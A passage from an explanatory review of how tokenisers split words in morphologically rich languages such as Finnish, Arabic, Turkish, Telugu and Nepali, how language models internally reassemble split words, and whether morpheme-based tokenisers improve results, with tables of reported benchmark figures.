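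The possessive suffix should be easy, because the last two letters of every test word identify it. Words meaning "our" something end in *-mme*. Poro, a model trained on Finnish, English and programming code, did worse at this than GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The tokenisers cut two of the words that Poro got wrong as follows:

| Word | Poro | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| *lyhtyjämme* (our lanterns) | *ly*, *hty*, *jämme* | *ly*, *ht*, *y*, *j*, *äm*, *me* |
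| *tarttumassamme* (in our infection) | *t*, *art*, *t*, *um*, *assamme* | *t*, *art*, *t*, *um*, *ass*, *am*, *me* |

Poro's last tokens join the possessive suffix to the case ending, so the model has to learn separately that *jämme* and *assamme* both include the meaning "our". The GPT tokeniser also misses the morpheme boundary, cutting through the middle of *-mme*, but it leaves the same last token, *me*, in both words. This fits Di Marco and Fraser's suggestion that consistent cuts matter more than correct ones. Moisio and colleagues offer the difference in tokenisation only as a possible explanation, and the models differ in many other ways.

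Models that work with characters do not necessarily generalise as humans do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained several such models on Spanish verbs and tested them on 15 invented verbs from an earlier study of Spanish speakers. The models learned the irregular pattern from real verbs, but none extended it to the invented verbs as people did.

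### Why no token can hold an Arabic root

In Turkish and Finnish, a tokeniser could in principle cut at every morpheme boundary. This is impossible with Arabic roots, whose letters are often separated by others, as in *kitāb* and *kātib*. The table shows these and two more words from the root *k-t-b*, with only the sounds written in ordinary Arabic spelling, which omits short vowels.

| Word | Letters as written | Longest runs of root letters |
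|---|---|---|
| *kataba* (he wrote) | k t b | ktb |
| *kitāb* (book) | k t ā b | kt, b |
| *kātib* (writer) | k ā t b | k, tb |
| *maktūb* (written) | m k t ū b | kt, b |

A token that covers the whole root of *maktūb* (*k-t-b*) has to include the *ū*, which belongs to the pattern. If the tokeniser separates the *ū*, it breaks the root in two, and the pieces differ from those in *kātib*. No way of splitting the words therefore gives *kataba*, *kātib* and *maktūb* a common token for their root. Splitting words into single letters would keep *k*, *t* and *b* the same in every word, but the model would have to work out which letters belong to the root, and the text would take up many more tokens.

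Some Arabic plurals change the pattern inside the word instead of adding a suffix. For example, the plural of *lajna* ("committee") is *lijān*. Arabic also has ordinary prefixes and suffixes, such as *-hā* ("her"), which a tokeniser can separate.

### Seven tokenisers and seven models

Alakeel and colleagues measured how well the tokenisers of seven models match Arabic morphemes, then tested whether the models could form Arabic words. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 3, Cohere's Command R7B, and two built mainly for Arabic, Fanar and ALLaM. Only Fanar's tokeniser is designed to respect morpheme boundaries.

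The tokenisers were tested on two collections that linguists had divided into morphemes, one of standard Arabic with about 293,000 words and one of Egyptian telephone conversations with about 128,000. The models were tested on 130 real combinations of root and pattern, and on 20 invented roots combined with five patterns each. Arabic grammar books write a pattern with the stand-in root *f-ʿ-l*, where *ʿ* is a consonant. Given the root *k-t-b* and the pattern *mafʿūl*, the model had to answer *maktūb*.

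The table gives the results for standard Arabic tokens and for English prompts with one solved example. All figures except the tokens per word are percentages.

| Model | Tokens per word | Boundary recall | Boundary precision | Real roots correct | Invented roots correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 85.2 | 23.1 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 56.9 | 52.0 |
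| Qwen 3 | 2.11 | 33.2 | 24.0 | 43.1 | 30.0 |
| Command R7B | 1.92 | 22.4 | 19.3 | 43.8 | 29.0 |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 66.9 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 27.2 | 18.8 | 26.2 | 10.0 |

GPT-4's tokeniser finds 85 per cent of the morpheme boundaries because it makes about three cuts per word. The gold standard has only 0.8 boundaries per word, so more than three-quarters of the cuts are wrong. GPT-4o's newer tokeniser cuts much less often and finds only 17 per cent of the boundaries. Yet both models formed nearly all the words, including those with invented roots. Separate programs for analysing Arabic can cut words accurately. One of them, Farasa, found 92 per cent of the boundaries, and 99 per cent of its cuts were correct.

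Alakeel and colleagues conclude that alignment between tokens and morphemes is neither necessary nor sufficient for forming Arabic words. GPT-4o's success with poorly aligned tokens is good evidence that alignment is not necessary. The evidence that it is not sufficient is weaker, because no tokeniser in the comparison was well aligned. Fanar's, despite its design, placed only 18 per cent of its cuts on a morpheme boundary. The study shows that Fanar's approach did not guarantee success, but not how a model with accurately aligned tokens would perform.

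The alignment measure also does not closely fit the task. The gold standards split words into consecutive pieces, such as a stem and a suffix, but do not separate the root from the pattern inside the stem. A tokeniser could therefore score perfectly on alignment and still hide every root. The affix test, in which the models attached affixes to a given word, corresponds better to these boundaries, but its scores do not follow alignment either. GPT-4o scored 91.9 per cent, GPT-4 88.5, ALLaM 69.2, Llama 3 68.1, Fanar 44.2 and Qwen 3 17.7.

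GPT-4's very short tokens might help it with Arabic roots, since they expose the single consonants. GPT-4o's success shows that a model doesn't need ordinary text split this finely, but its tokeniser probably also cuts invented words into small pieces. Alakeel and colleagues report tokens per word only for real text, so their figures cannot settle whether short tokens help.

### Size, training and instructions

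The two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, differ from the other five in more than their tokenisers. OpenAI has not published their sizes, but both are probably much larger than the others, which have about 7 to 9 billion parameters. With only seven models, two of them far ahead, a correlation between alignment and accuracy mostly reflects whatever else sets those two apart.

Within a single family of models, larger versions do better. On real Turkish roots, Aya rose from 13.3 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 21.0 with 35 billion, and Qwen 2.5 from 15.8 per cent with 7 billion to 24.1 with 32 billion. Comparing models within a family is better than comparing them across developers, because each family has its own training methods. Lesci and colleagues similarly found that larger English models lose less when a string has no token of its own. But even the larger versions of Aya and Qwen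 2.5 did no better than joining the affixes at random.

Training data also matters. ALLaM and Fanar did better than the other small models on real Arabic roots. ALLaM's advantage disappeared with invented roots, where it sometimes wrote a real word that resembled the correct answer. Across languages, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) gave models 30 invented words to put into the plural and found that the number of speakers predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did. Languages with more speakers usually have more text online, so this result points to an effect of training data.

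The scores also depend on how well a model follows instructions. With the same tokeniser, Fanar formed 52 per cent of the invented words when given an English prompt and one example, but 2 per cent when given an Arabic prompt and no example. Alakeel and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate knowledge of Arabic word structure from the ability to follow instructions, and they make no causal claim about tokenisation. They suggest that strong models use general reasoning to compensate for poorly placed token boundaries, which fits their results but remains untested.

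### Arabic word forms in 2026

Newer models still make many errors when a test requires more knowledge of grammar. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a dictionary form, an English translation and a list of grammatical features, and asked for the matching Arabic form. Some questions described a form that does not exist, and the model had to say so. The test has 663,804 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ten solved examples and English instructions.

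| Model | Parameters | Without vowel marks | With vowel marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | not published | 67.0 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not published | 60.7 | 49.7 |
| Fanar-2 | 27 billion | 36.5 | 21.5 |
| Jais-2 | 70 billion | 20.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| ALLaM | 7 billion | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| Jais-2 | 8 billion | 10.1 | 3.4 |

Jais-2, another model family built for Arabic, scored about twice as high with 70 billion parameters as with 8 billion when vowel marks were ignored. Fanar-2 beat the larger Jais-2 with fewer than half the parameters, so size explains only part of the differences. Some low scores again occurred because a model failed to do the task at all. When given no examples, the smaller Jais-2 answered *kitāb* ("book") to 30,085 unrelated questions.

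GPT-5.4's 67 per cent on YallaMorph and GPT-4o's 97 per cent on Alakeel's invented words come from different tasks, so they do not show that GPT-5.4 is worse at Arabic. Alakeel's prompt supplied the pattern, and the model only had to replace the stand-in consonants with the letters of the root. In YallaMorph, the model has to choose the pattern that the grammar requires. GPT-5.4 was right on only 12.5 per cent of the questions where the correct answer was that the form does not exist. *Maktab* ("office"), for example, has no feminine, and adding the feminine ending gives *maktaba*, which means "library". On forms that do exist, GPT-5.4 was right about 75 per cent of the time without vowel marks.

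Its accuracy was 83.9 per cent on forms in a large Arabic word-frequency list and 71.1 per cent on forms not in it. Reda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies strongly on memorised forms. But 71 per cent accuracy on unlisted forms also suggests considerable ability to build words it has rarely or never seen. The frequency of the dictionary word made little difference, while unusual combinations of grammatical features were clearly harder, which resembles GPT-4's trouble with long chains of Turkish affixes. Reda and colleagues did not compare tokenisers, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from tokenisation.

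## How models put words back together

Models handle many badly split words correctly because their early layers combine a word's tokens into one vector that represents the whole word. Researchers call this detokenisation, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues.

In each layer, attention lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. In models that generate text, attention can't draw on later tokens, so a word's last token is the first whose vector can combine information from all the word's pieces.

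Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, illustrate the process with *unhappiness*, cut into *un*, *h* and *appiness*.

1. The model fetches one embedding for each token. The vector for *appiness* contains nothing about *un*.
2. In the first few layers, attention passes information about *un* and *h* to the vector for *appiness*.
3. Feed-forward networks add information about the whole word, until the vector at the last token represents *unhappiness*.
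4. The last token's vector loses its information about the separate pieces, and later layers work with the word.

### Evidence for a whole-word vector

Kaplan and colleagues split words that have their own token into pieces, such as *cats* into *ca* and *ts*. At each layer of Llama 2 7B, they compared the vector of the last piece with the model's table of embeddings. Around layer 15, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80 per cent of cases. When they broke up the words with spelling mistakes instead, the figure was about 40 per cent.

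Words that normally take several tokens have no entry in the table. For these, the researchers copied the last token's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64 per cent of cases, although the new prompt contained none of the word's tokens. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may have no whole-word representation of these words, or it may be unable to spell them from one.

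The feed-forward networks are essential for recovering the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing*, then removed the few feed-forward updates that pointed to the whole word. The share of words recovered fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect. They also split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. Accuracy was 88 per cent with no updates removed, 74 per cent after random removals and 41 per cent after removing the updates for the country's name, so the model relies on the recovered word to answer.

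Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give evidence for the last step in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained simple classifiers to identify nearby tokens from a token's vector. At the last token of a word such as *northeastern*, which Llama 2 cuts into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, the classifiers quickly lost the ability to identify the preceding token, and even the last token itself. Other tokens did not show this drop. This fits the attention pattern that Kaplan and colleagues measured in two-token words, where the second token's attention to the first was high for two or three layers and then fell by up to 90 per cent.

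When a classifier fails to find information, the model may still store it in a form that the classifier cannot read. Erasure is also a poor way to find out which words a model knows. Feucht and colleagues used it to search Wikipedia articles for sequences that the model treats as units, and found fewer than 2 per cent of the multi-token words.

### Why some cuts are easier to repair

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to study how models put words back together. To find which part of a model causes an effect, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and check whether the result changes.

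Llama 2 7B recovers *poor* well from *po* and *or*, but recovers *error* badly from *err* and *or*. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one early attention layer from the run on *poor* into the run on *error*, and the model then partly treated *err* and *or* as *poor*. Across many pairs that share their last token, this closed 53 per cent of the gap between a failed recovery and a successful one. For pairs that share their first token, such as *folder* (*fo*, *lder*) and *food* (*fo*, *od*), copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward network in the same layer closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier token, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

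They found this division of work in all twelve models they tested. For two-token words, newer designs that encode the relative positions of tokens needed one to five layers to close 80 per cent of the gap, and older designs needed five to ten. In Llama 2, two-token words took until layer 2 and six-token words until layer 6.

Their results also offer evidence on whether models can more easily put a word back together when it is split at morpheme boundaries. The table shows how closely the vector for a split word matched the vector for the same word as one token, where 1 is a perfect match.

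| Word | Successful split | Match | Failed split | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *shown* | *sh*, *own* | 0.96 | *show*, *n* | 0.29 |
| *median* | *med*, *ian* | 0.92 | *media*, *n* | 0.26 |
| *cried* | *c*, *ried* | 0.92 | *cr*, *ied* | 0.29 |

The model failed to recover *shown* from *show* and *n*, the only split here at a morpheme boundary. Its most likely continuation was *ights*, as if *n* were the start of *nights*. Similarly, Llama 2 recovered *advanced* from *ad* and *vanced* but not from *advance* and *d*.

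Busigin and Pinter chose the words in the table from those with the largest differences between splits, so these words are not typical. A single letter is probably an especially difficult last token, because it can begin so many words. Kaplan's splits with *-ing*, *-ion* and *-est* were also at morpheme boundaries, and the model recovered 85 per cent of them. Still, the examples show that a linguistically correct split is not always the easiest for a model to repair.

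The match affects what the model predicts next. In the best-matching fifth of the splits, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the worst-matching fifth.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward networks as retrieving words from an internal lexicon, but Busigin and Pinter found evidence against this. When they gradually increased the strength of one network's output, recovery improved smoothly, without the sudden jump they would expect if the network looked up a stored entry.

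### Adding the pieces together

A model could build a word more simply by adding the vectors of its pieces. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested how close this sum comes to the whole word's vector. They took 3,432 English words that have their own token and split each into two other tokens, such as *limit* into *li* and *mit*. They added the two tokens' vectors and used 2,745 of the words to find the rotation that best matched the sums to the whole words' vectors. On the remaining words, they checked whether each rotated sum was closest to the right word's vector.

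Adding the vectors worked better than multiplying them or taking their difference. It also worked better for words with several morphemes, such as *prepared*, than for words with one, such as *progress*. Peng and colleagues had expected this, because the meaning of a word like *prepared* comes partly from its parts. However, they did not choose the splits to match morpheme boundaries. Words with several morphemes tend to be longer, so they may be easier to identify from their pieces. For example, few English words end in *umeric*.

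The six models differed in how well the sums matched the whole words. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the match was good in nearly every layer. In Llama 3, it almost disappeared after the embedding layer when the model received the pieces separately, but became strong in the middle layers when the model received them together. Peng and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 may rely more on memorised combinations.

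### Text fed one letter at a time

The hardest test of recovery is to give a model single letters, so it must work out every word from its spelling. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice science questions in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one set of these questions.

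| Model | Ordinary tokens | Single letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 52.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.5 | 25.1 |

Two of these models lost almost nothing, while Mistral 7B fell to about the level of guessing. Within a family, larger models did better, but size does not explain the difference between Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. *Broken Tokens?* reports a similar spread on the same questions. When the input was split into single letters, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3.6 points and OLMo 2 7B lost 49, so the paper's general conclusion that models are robust does not hold equally for all of them.

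To see whether the models rebuilt words, Yang and colleagues compared the letters' vectors with the embedding table at each layer. They counted an ordinary token as recovered if it was among the five closest entries for any letter. At the best layer, the models recovered 51 to 97 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model and the questions. Two interventions suggest this recovery matters. Removing the recovered tokens from the vectors sharply lowered accuracy if it began in an early layer, but had little effect if it began in a late one. Preventing the letters of a token from attending to one another in the first five layers reduced recovery.

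The recovery score alone does not predict accuracy. On the questions in the table, Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70 per cent of the tokens and lost 36 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5 7B recovered 54 per cent and lost two points. Yang and colleagues found that Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, and they think early recovery matters most. They could not fully explain the differences between model families. Longer tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen2.5 7B, which recovered 86 per cent of two-letter tokens and 39 per cent of those with five or more letters.

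### Tolerance that grows during training

A model's vocabulary usually allows many ways of splitting the same word into tokens. For example, *probable* can be one token or *prob* and *able*. Retokenisation replaces the usual tokens with others that spell the same text. A model that treated all the versions alike would have complete retokenisation symmetry. Ordinary training does little to teach this, because the tokeniser always splits a given text in the same way.

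Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that models partly learn to treat different tokenisations of the same text alike. They compared the internal vectors of OLMo 2 7B for usual and unusual tokenisations of the same programming problems, using copies of the model saved during training. As training went on, the vectors for the two versions became more alike, though never identical, in every layer except the last, where the difference grew.

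In another experiment, Jain and colleagues gave the model a Wikipedia passage split into unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in its usual tokens, with a prompt stating that the two were identical. The first copy helps the model predict the second only if the model can tell which tokens spell the same text. Without the first copy, the average prediction error was about 2.5 nats per token, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 8 per cent. With it, the error was 0.06 nats, equivalent to about 94 per cent. This ability also developed gradually during training.

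The model had therefore learned a lot about which strings its tokens stand for, far more than the some information about letters that Sato and Sasano found in embeddings. But matching two copies of a text is easier than counting or listing the letters in a word. Jain and colleagues describe the knowledge of characters found in earlier studies as partial.

Retokenisation still affected the model's answers. OLMo 2 7B solved programming problems less often when the prompt used unusual tokens, although its results with both kinds of prompt improved together during training. Some problems became solvable only when the prompt was tokenised unusually, so the remaining sensitivity is not always harmful. Of the models tested, Qwen3 8B had the smallest gap, while Gemma 3 and Pythia had larger ones. This incomplete tolerance also fits Haslett's finding that shared tokens still influence how GPT-4o and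 Llama 3 judge meaning.

### Invented drug names

When a word is new, a model has no whole-word representation to recover, but it can still use a familiar affix. Drug names test this well because their affixes follow an official system. The ending *-cillin* marks a group of antibiotics that includes ampicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined real affixes with invented stems to make names such as *dimicillin*. Control names such as *dimiglimto* had invented endings as well.

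They asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and three medical models, to choose a definition for each name. The options were the drug class that the affix implies, two unrelated classes and "non-existent drug". The models chose the implied class more often for names with a real affix than for fully invented ones, and this effect was stronger in larger models. In a separate task, models also accepted such names as real when asked whether the drug was suitable for a particular illness. Models often accepted even *tablecillin* as a medicine.

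A doctor might make the same guess from a name's form, but the models seldom presented it as a guess. In an analysis of three models, between 66 and 98 per cent of the answers that accepted an invented name as real expressed no uncertainty. Mo and colleagues also asked three smaller models to explain their choices for 70 invented names. Qwen2.5 7B chose the implied class 41 times but mentioned the affix in only eight of the explanations for those choices.

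The same shortcut causes errors about real drugs. OLMo 3 7B described *antazoline* as working like *naphazoline*, and attributed the targets and clinical trials of other drugs ending in *-ciclib* to *seliciclib*. To measure how often models rely on the affix, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the affix or both in 653 real names and compared the models' answers. In the multiple-choice task, OLMo 3 7B relied mainly on the affix for 120 drugs and on the whole name for 115. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 206 and 157. The test gave no reliable signal for most of the remaining names.

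Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where the affix has its effect. They copied vectors into a fully invented name from the version with the real affix. In OLMo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the probability of the implied drug class most strongly at the last token of the name, roughly in layers 2 to 10, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Copying vectors from a version with the real stem had a much weaker effect. The affix therefore acts at about the same place and depth as detokenisation. They could also make OLMo 3 7B rely more or less on the affix by shifting its vectors along a single direction in layer 8.

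The models do not seem to need the tokeniser to separate these affixes cleanly from their stems. Mo and colleagues measured how far each drug name's tokens departed from a clean split between stem and affix, and found no significant correlation with reliance on the affix in any of six combinations of model and task. But the test used the tokens of the real names, and an invented stem can change how the tokeniser cuts the affix. Mo and colleagues do not list the tokens of names such as *dimicillin*, so an affix may often keep the same final token even when the cut is in the wrong place. That would fit Di Marco and Fraser's finding that consistent cuts help.

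When Mo and colleagues attached each affix to ten invented stems, some affixes had an effect with every stem and others with only a few. They describe the reliable affixes as few in the main text but as widespread in an appendix, so it is unclear how many there are.

### Which words remain exposed

According to Hofmann's two-route account, a model can recover a word's meaning only if it has seen the word or its pieces often enough in training. The drug names give some direct evidence for this. Mo and colleagues counted how often each name occurs in OLMo 3's training text and found that 37 of the 653 never appear. In the multiple-choice task, the model relied more on the affix for rarer names (a correlation of −0.21) and more on the whole name for more common ones (0.17). Both correlations are weak but in the expected direction. During training, the model also learned what the affixes mean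 before it learned about individual drugs.

A model may therefore give a rare word with a familiar affix a plausible meaning that is wrong in its details. It has even less information about a rare word whose stem the tokeniser has broken up, such as *templatize* in BERT.

These are also the words that the studies of detokenisation cover least well. Feucht and colleagues tested only names that the models knew, and Busigin and Pinter could use only words with their own token, because they needed an intact version for comparison. They found an early sign of failure. A simple classifier could distinguish well-recovered from badly recovered words using the vector at the last token in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 94 per cent of the time, although the test left out the middle 60 per cent of cases. A program could use this signal to flag misread words before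 the model answers, but nobody yet knows whether it works for words that always take several tokens.

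## Tokenisers built around morpheme boundaries

Models learn to compensate for many poorly placed splits, but they do so least reliably in rare words. A developer can instead build a tokeniser that splits words at morpheme boundaries and train a model with it. This experiment can test causation, which the 70-language correlation could not.

### Forbidding merges across a boundary

MorphBPE, which Asgari and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the counting and joining of ordinary byte-pair encoding and adds one rule. As Shrestha and Pradhan (2026) in *Preserving Morphemes* summarise it, no merge may cross a morpheme boundary in a gold standard. The choice of the next pair becomes

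(*a*, *b*) = arg max *f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*x*, *y*)

where *f*<sub>*M*</sub> counts a pair only if both units lie inside the same morpheme. The next table applies this to the four French verbs, with a dot at the boundary between stem and suffix.

| Merge | Count | *montrons* (5) | *entrons* (4) | *portons* (3) | *mourons* (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | m o n t r · o n s | e n t r · o n s | p o r t · o n s | m o u r · o n s |
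| o + n | 19 | m on t r · on s | e n t r · on s | p o r t · on s | m o u r · on s |
| on + s | 14 | m on t r · ons | e n t r · ons | p o r t · ons | m o u r · ons |
| t + r | 9 | m on tr · ons | e n tr · ons | p o r t · ons | m o u r · ons |

The first two merges are the same as before. Ordinary BPE then joined *r* and *ons*, which occur together 11 times, but that merge is now forbidden because it crosses a morpheme boundary. The most frequent permitted pair is *t* and *r*, which occurs nine times, and *ons* remains a separate token in all four words. After ten more merges, the words consist of *montr*, *entr*, *port* and *mour*, each followed by *ons*, and no permitted merge remains. Ordinary BPE would go on to make each word a single token.

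The rule protects only words whose morpheme boundaries are marked. French *marrons* ("chestnuts") consists of *marron* and the plural *-s*. If the tokeniser applies the merges above to unmarked text, it joins *on* and *s* in this word too and produces *m*, *a*, *r*, *r* and *ons*. To avoid this, a developer also has to mark the boundaries in new text, which requires a morphological analyser, a program that divides words into morphemes.

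Asgari and colleagues reported lower training loss and faster learning with MorphBPE. Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, object that many studies of this kind treat lower loss as proof of a better model. Training loss is normally an average per token, and short tokens are easier to predict, so the loss can fall just because the tokeniser splits text into more pieces. A fair comparison needs either a measure such as bits per byte or a test on real tasks.

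### Telugu, Hindi and English

Vemula and colleagues tested tokenisers on real tasks. They trained 72 BERT-style models in English, Hindi and Telugu, which is agglutinative. Each model had 8.5 million parameters, excluding its embedding table, and trained for 175,000 steps on text from a collection of 10 million sentences. They mainly compared BPE and Unigram, applying each to ordinary text and to text that a program had already divided into morphemes. The two programs were Morfessor, which uses only statistics, and a rule-based analyser, which they used only for Telugu.

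The table gives the average score in Telugu over tasks such as judging sentiment, finding names and recognising paraphrases.

| Tokeniser | Text divided first by | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 50,277 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | nothing | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| BPE | Morfessor | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| BPE | analyser | 67.7 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Unigram | nothing | 73.3 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| Unigram | Morfessor | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
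| Unigram | analyser | 73.9 | 74.4 | 74.3 |

Dividing the text with Morfessor before applying BPE raised BPE's average by about two points. Switching from BPE to Unigram, which uses no information about morphemes, raised the average by 7 to 11.5 points. Dividing the text before applying Unigram raised its average slightly with the smallest vocabulary and lowered it by up to three points with the largest.

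To measure alignment, the researchers used the analyser to build a gold standard of about 8,000 Telugu words and calculated each tokeniser's boundary F1. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average score (*p* = 0.047). After adjustment for the algorithm and for any earlier division of the text, F1 still predicted results on the grammatical tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and parsing (*p* = 0.033), but not on the others. These tests had only 18 data points, and Vemula and colleagues call the adjusted results exploratory. Hindi and English had 12 data points each, too few for the same analysis.

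They also tested whether Unigram did better because it shortened the text more or spread it more evenly over the vocabulary, but found no correlation with either and leave the reason open. The BPE models did surprisingly poorly, barely beating models that read single characters. Shrestha and Pradhan found a much smaller gap between BPE and Unigram in Nepali, so the Telugu figures may exaggerate how much the algorithm matters in other languages.

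### Vocabulary size in Turkish

Developers can also expose more morphemes without an analyser by choosing the right vocabulary size. For *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, Altinok (2026) trained WordPiece tokenisers with vocabularies of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens on 5, 20 or 80 gigabytes of Turkish text, then trained a BERT-style model with each.

Very small vocabularies split words almost into letters. Large ones store many inflected forms whole and split others badly, such as *evleriniz* ("your houses"), which became *evlerini* and *z*. Among the sizes Altinok considers practical, 32,000 tokens gave the highest average boundary F1, 0.68, compared with 0.63 at 5,000 and 0.61 at 52,000. Altinok recommends 32,000 to 52,000 tokens for general use and concludes that aligning tokens with morphemes helps with grammar more than with meaning.

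The results support the recommendation better than they support the conclusion. With tokenisers trained on 5 gigabytes of text, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 52,000 tokens made alignment worse, but accuracy rose from 83 to 93 per cent in labelling parts of speech and from 43 to 68 per cent in parsing. In the tables, scores for grammatical acceptability and sentiment peak at 52,000 or 128,000 tokens, although Altinok writes that they peak at 20,000 to 32,000, where alignment is best.

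This part of the study also compares ordinary tokenisers with one another, but Altinok tested morpheme-based units only in a small, older type of neural network. Its F1 for finding names was about 75 with morphemes, 70 with characters and 50 with whole words. The whole-word network treated every word outside its vocabulary as unknown, so its low score mainly shows that Turkish words need splitting somehow. For Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, Altinok cites a 2023 comparison by Toraman and colleagues, in which a morpheme-based tokeniser scored slightly below BPE and WordPiece.

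### A Nepali tokeniser based on a grammar

Shrestha and Pradhan ran the most carefully controlled of these comparisons. In Nepali, *sarkār* ("government") also appears as *sarkārle*, *sarkārko* and *sarkārmā*, and ordinary BPE gives each frequent form its own vocabulary entry. Their program, Papaya, uses rules from a published grammar to insert an invisible marker before each ending, and BPE then cannot merge across the marker. If the rules cannot analyse a rare word, Papaya uses a simpler list of endings.

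The researchers trained GPT-style models with 17 million parameters and a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens on the same 400,000 web documents, three times for each main tokeniser. Papaya produced 1.63 tokens per word and plain BPE 1.40, so the same text was 16 per cent longer with Papaya. Because a training step covers a fixed number of tokens, one pass through the documents took 3,061 steps with Papaya and 2,633 with BPE. The Papaya model therefore got more training from the same text. To correct for this, the researchers also trained a BPE model for as many steps as the Papaya model, so it read some documents twice.

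The last column of the table shows how well the models, after further training, found names containing a word that did not appear in that training. All results except those in the second row come from one pass through the documents.

| Tokeniser | Tokens per word | Boundary F1 | Bits per byte | F1 on names with unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 1.40 | 0.218 | 0.4971 | 0.508 |
| BPE, as many steps as Papaya | 1.40 | 0.218 | 0.4863 | 0.529 |
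| Morfessor, then BPE | 1.46 | 0.457 | 0.4871 | 0.567 |
| Unigram | 1.78 | 0.525 | 0.4849 | 0.585 |
| Papaya, then BPE | 1.63 | 0.859 | 0.4809 | 0.592 |
| BPE with vowel signs cut off | 4.40 | 0.177 | 0.5124 | 0.600 |

After one pass, Papaya seemed to lower bits per byte by 3.3 per cent, but about two-thirds of this came from the extra steps. With equal steps, the reduction was 1.1 per cent. It was 0.9 per cent with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and 1.6 per cent with 32,000.

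Even this gain did not depend on accurate boundaries. With as many steps as Papaya, the Morfessor version reached 0.4802 bits per byte, slightly better than Papaya's 0.4809, although Morfessor alone found only 31 per cent of the boundaries that seven native speakers had marked in 607 test words. Similarly, in the Tagalog experiment, consistent but wrong cuts helped translation about as much as correct ones.

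The difference nearly disappeared on downstream tasks. With equal training steps, Papaya did not significantly improve the overall score for finding names, and it made no difference to labelling parts of speech or sorting news articles. The only remaining benefit was on names containing unseen words, where Papaya's F1 was 6.3 points higher (*p* = 0.001). The test text for finding names and labelling parts of speech already had endings separated from their words, so there was less for Papaya to separate, which may have hidden some of its benefit.

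The last row of the table further weakens the case for morphemes. In that control, the tokeniser cut every vowel sign away from its consonant, which makes no linguistic sense, yet the model did just as well on unseen names. The gain on new words may therefore come from finer cutting of any kind. Papaya still has the advantage of achieving this with 1.63 tokens per word instead of 4.40, and its model predicts text much better.

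### Longer text and worse prediction in Turkish

In Turkish, a morpheme-based tokeniser made prediction worse. *Morpheus* (Şakar, 2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the probability of a morpheme boundary at each gap between letters. The network learned partly from Morfessor's cuts and partly from how useful the resulting pieces were for representing words.

A yes-or-no cut would block that second signal, because training needs quantities that change smoothly. Şakar's network therefore calculates the probability *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*) that exactly *k* boundaries come before letter *j*, which means that the letter belongs to piece *k* + 1:

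*f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*) = *f*<sub>*j*−1</sub>(*k*) × (1 − *p*<sub>*j*−1</sub>) + *f*<sub>*j*−1</sub>(*k* − 1) × *p*<sub>*j*−1</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*j*−1</sub> is the probability of a boundary just before letter *j*. If *evler* ("houses") has a boundary probability of 0.1 after the first *e* and 0.9 after the *v*, the probability that exactly one boundary precedes the *l* is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. After training, the network makes ordinary cuts.

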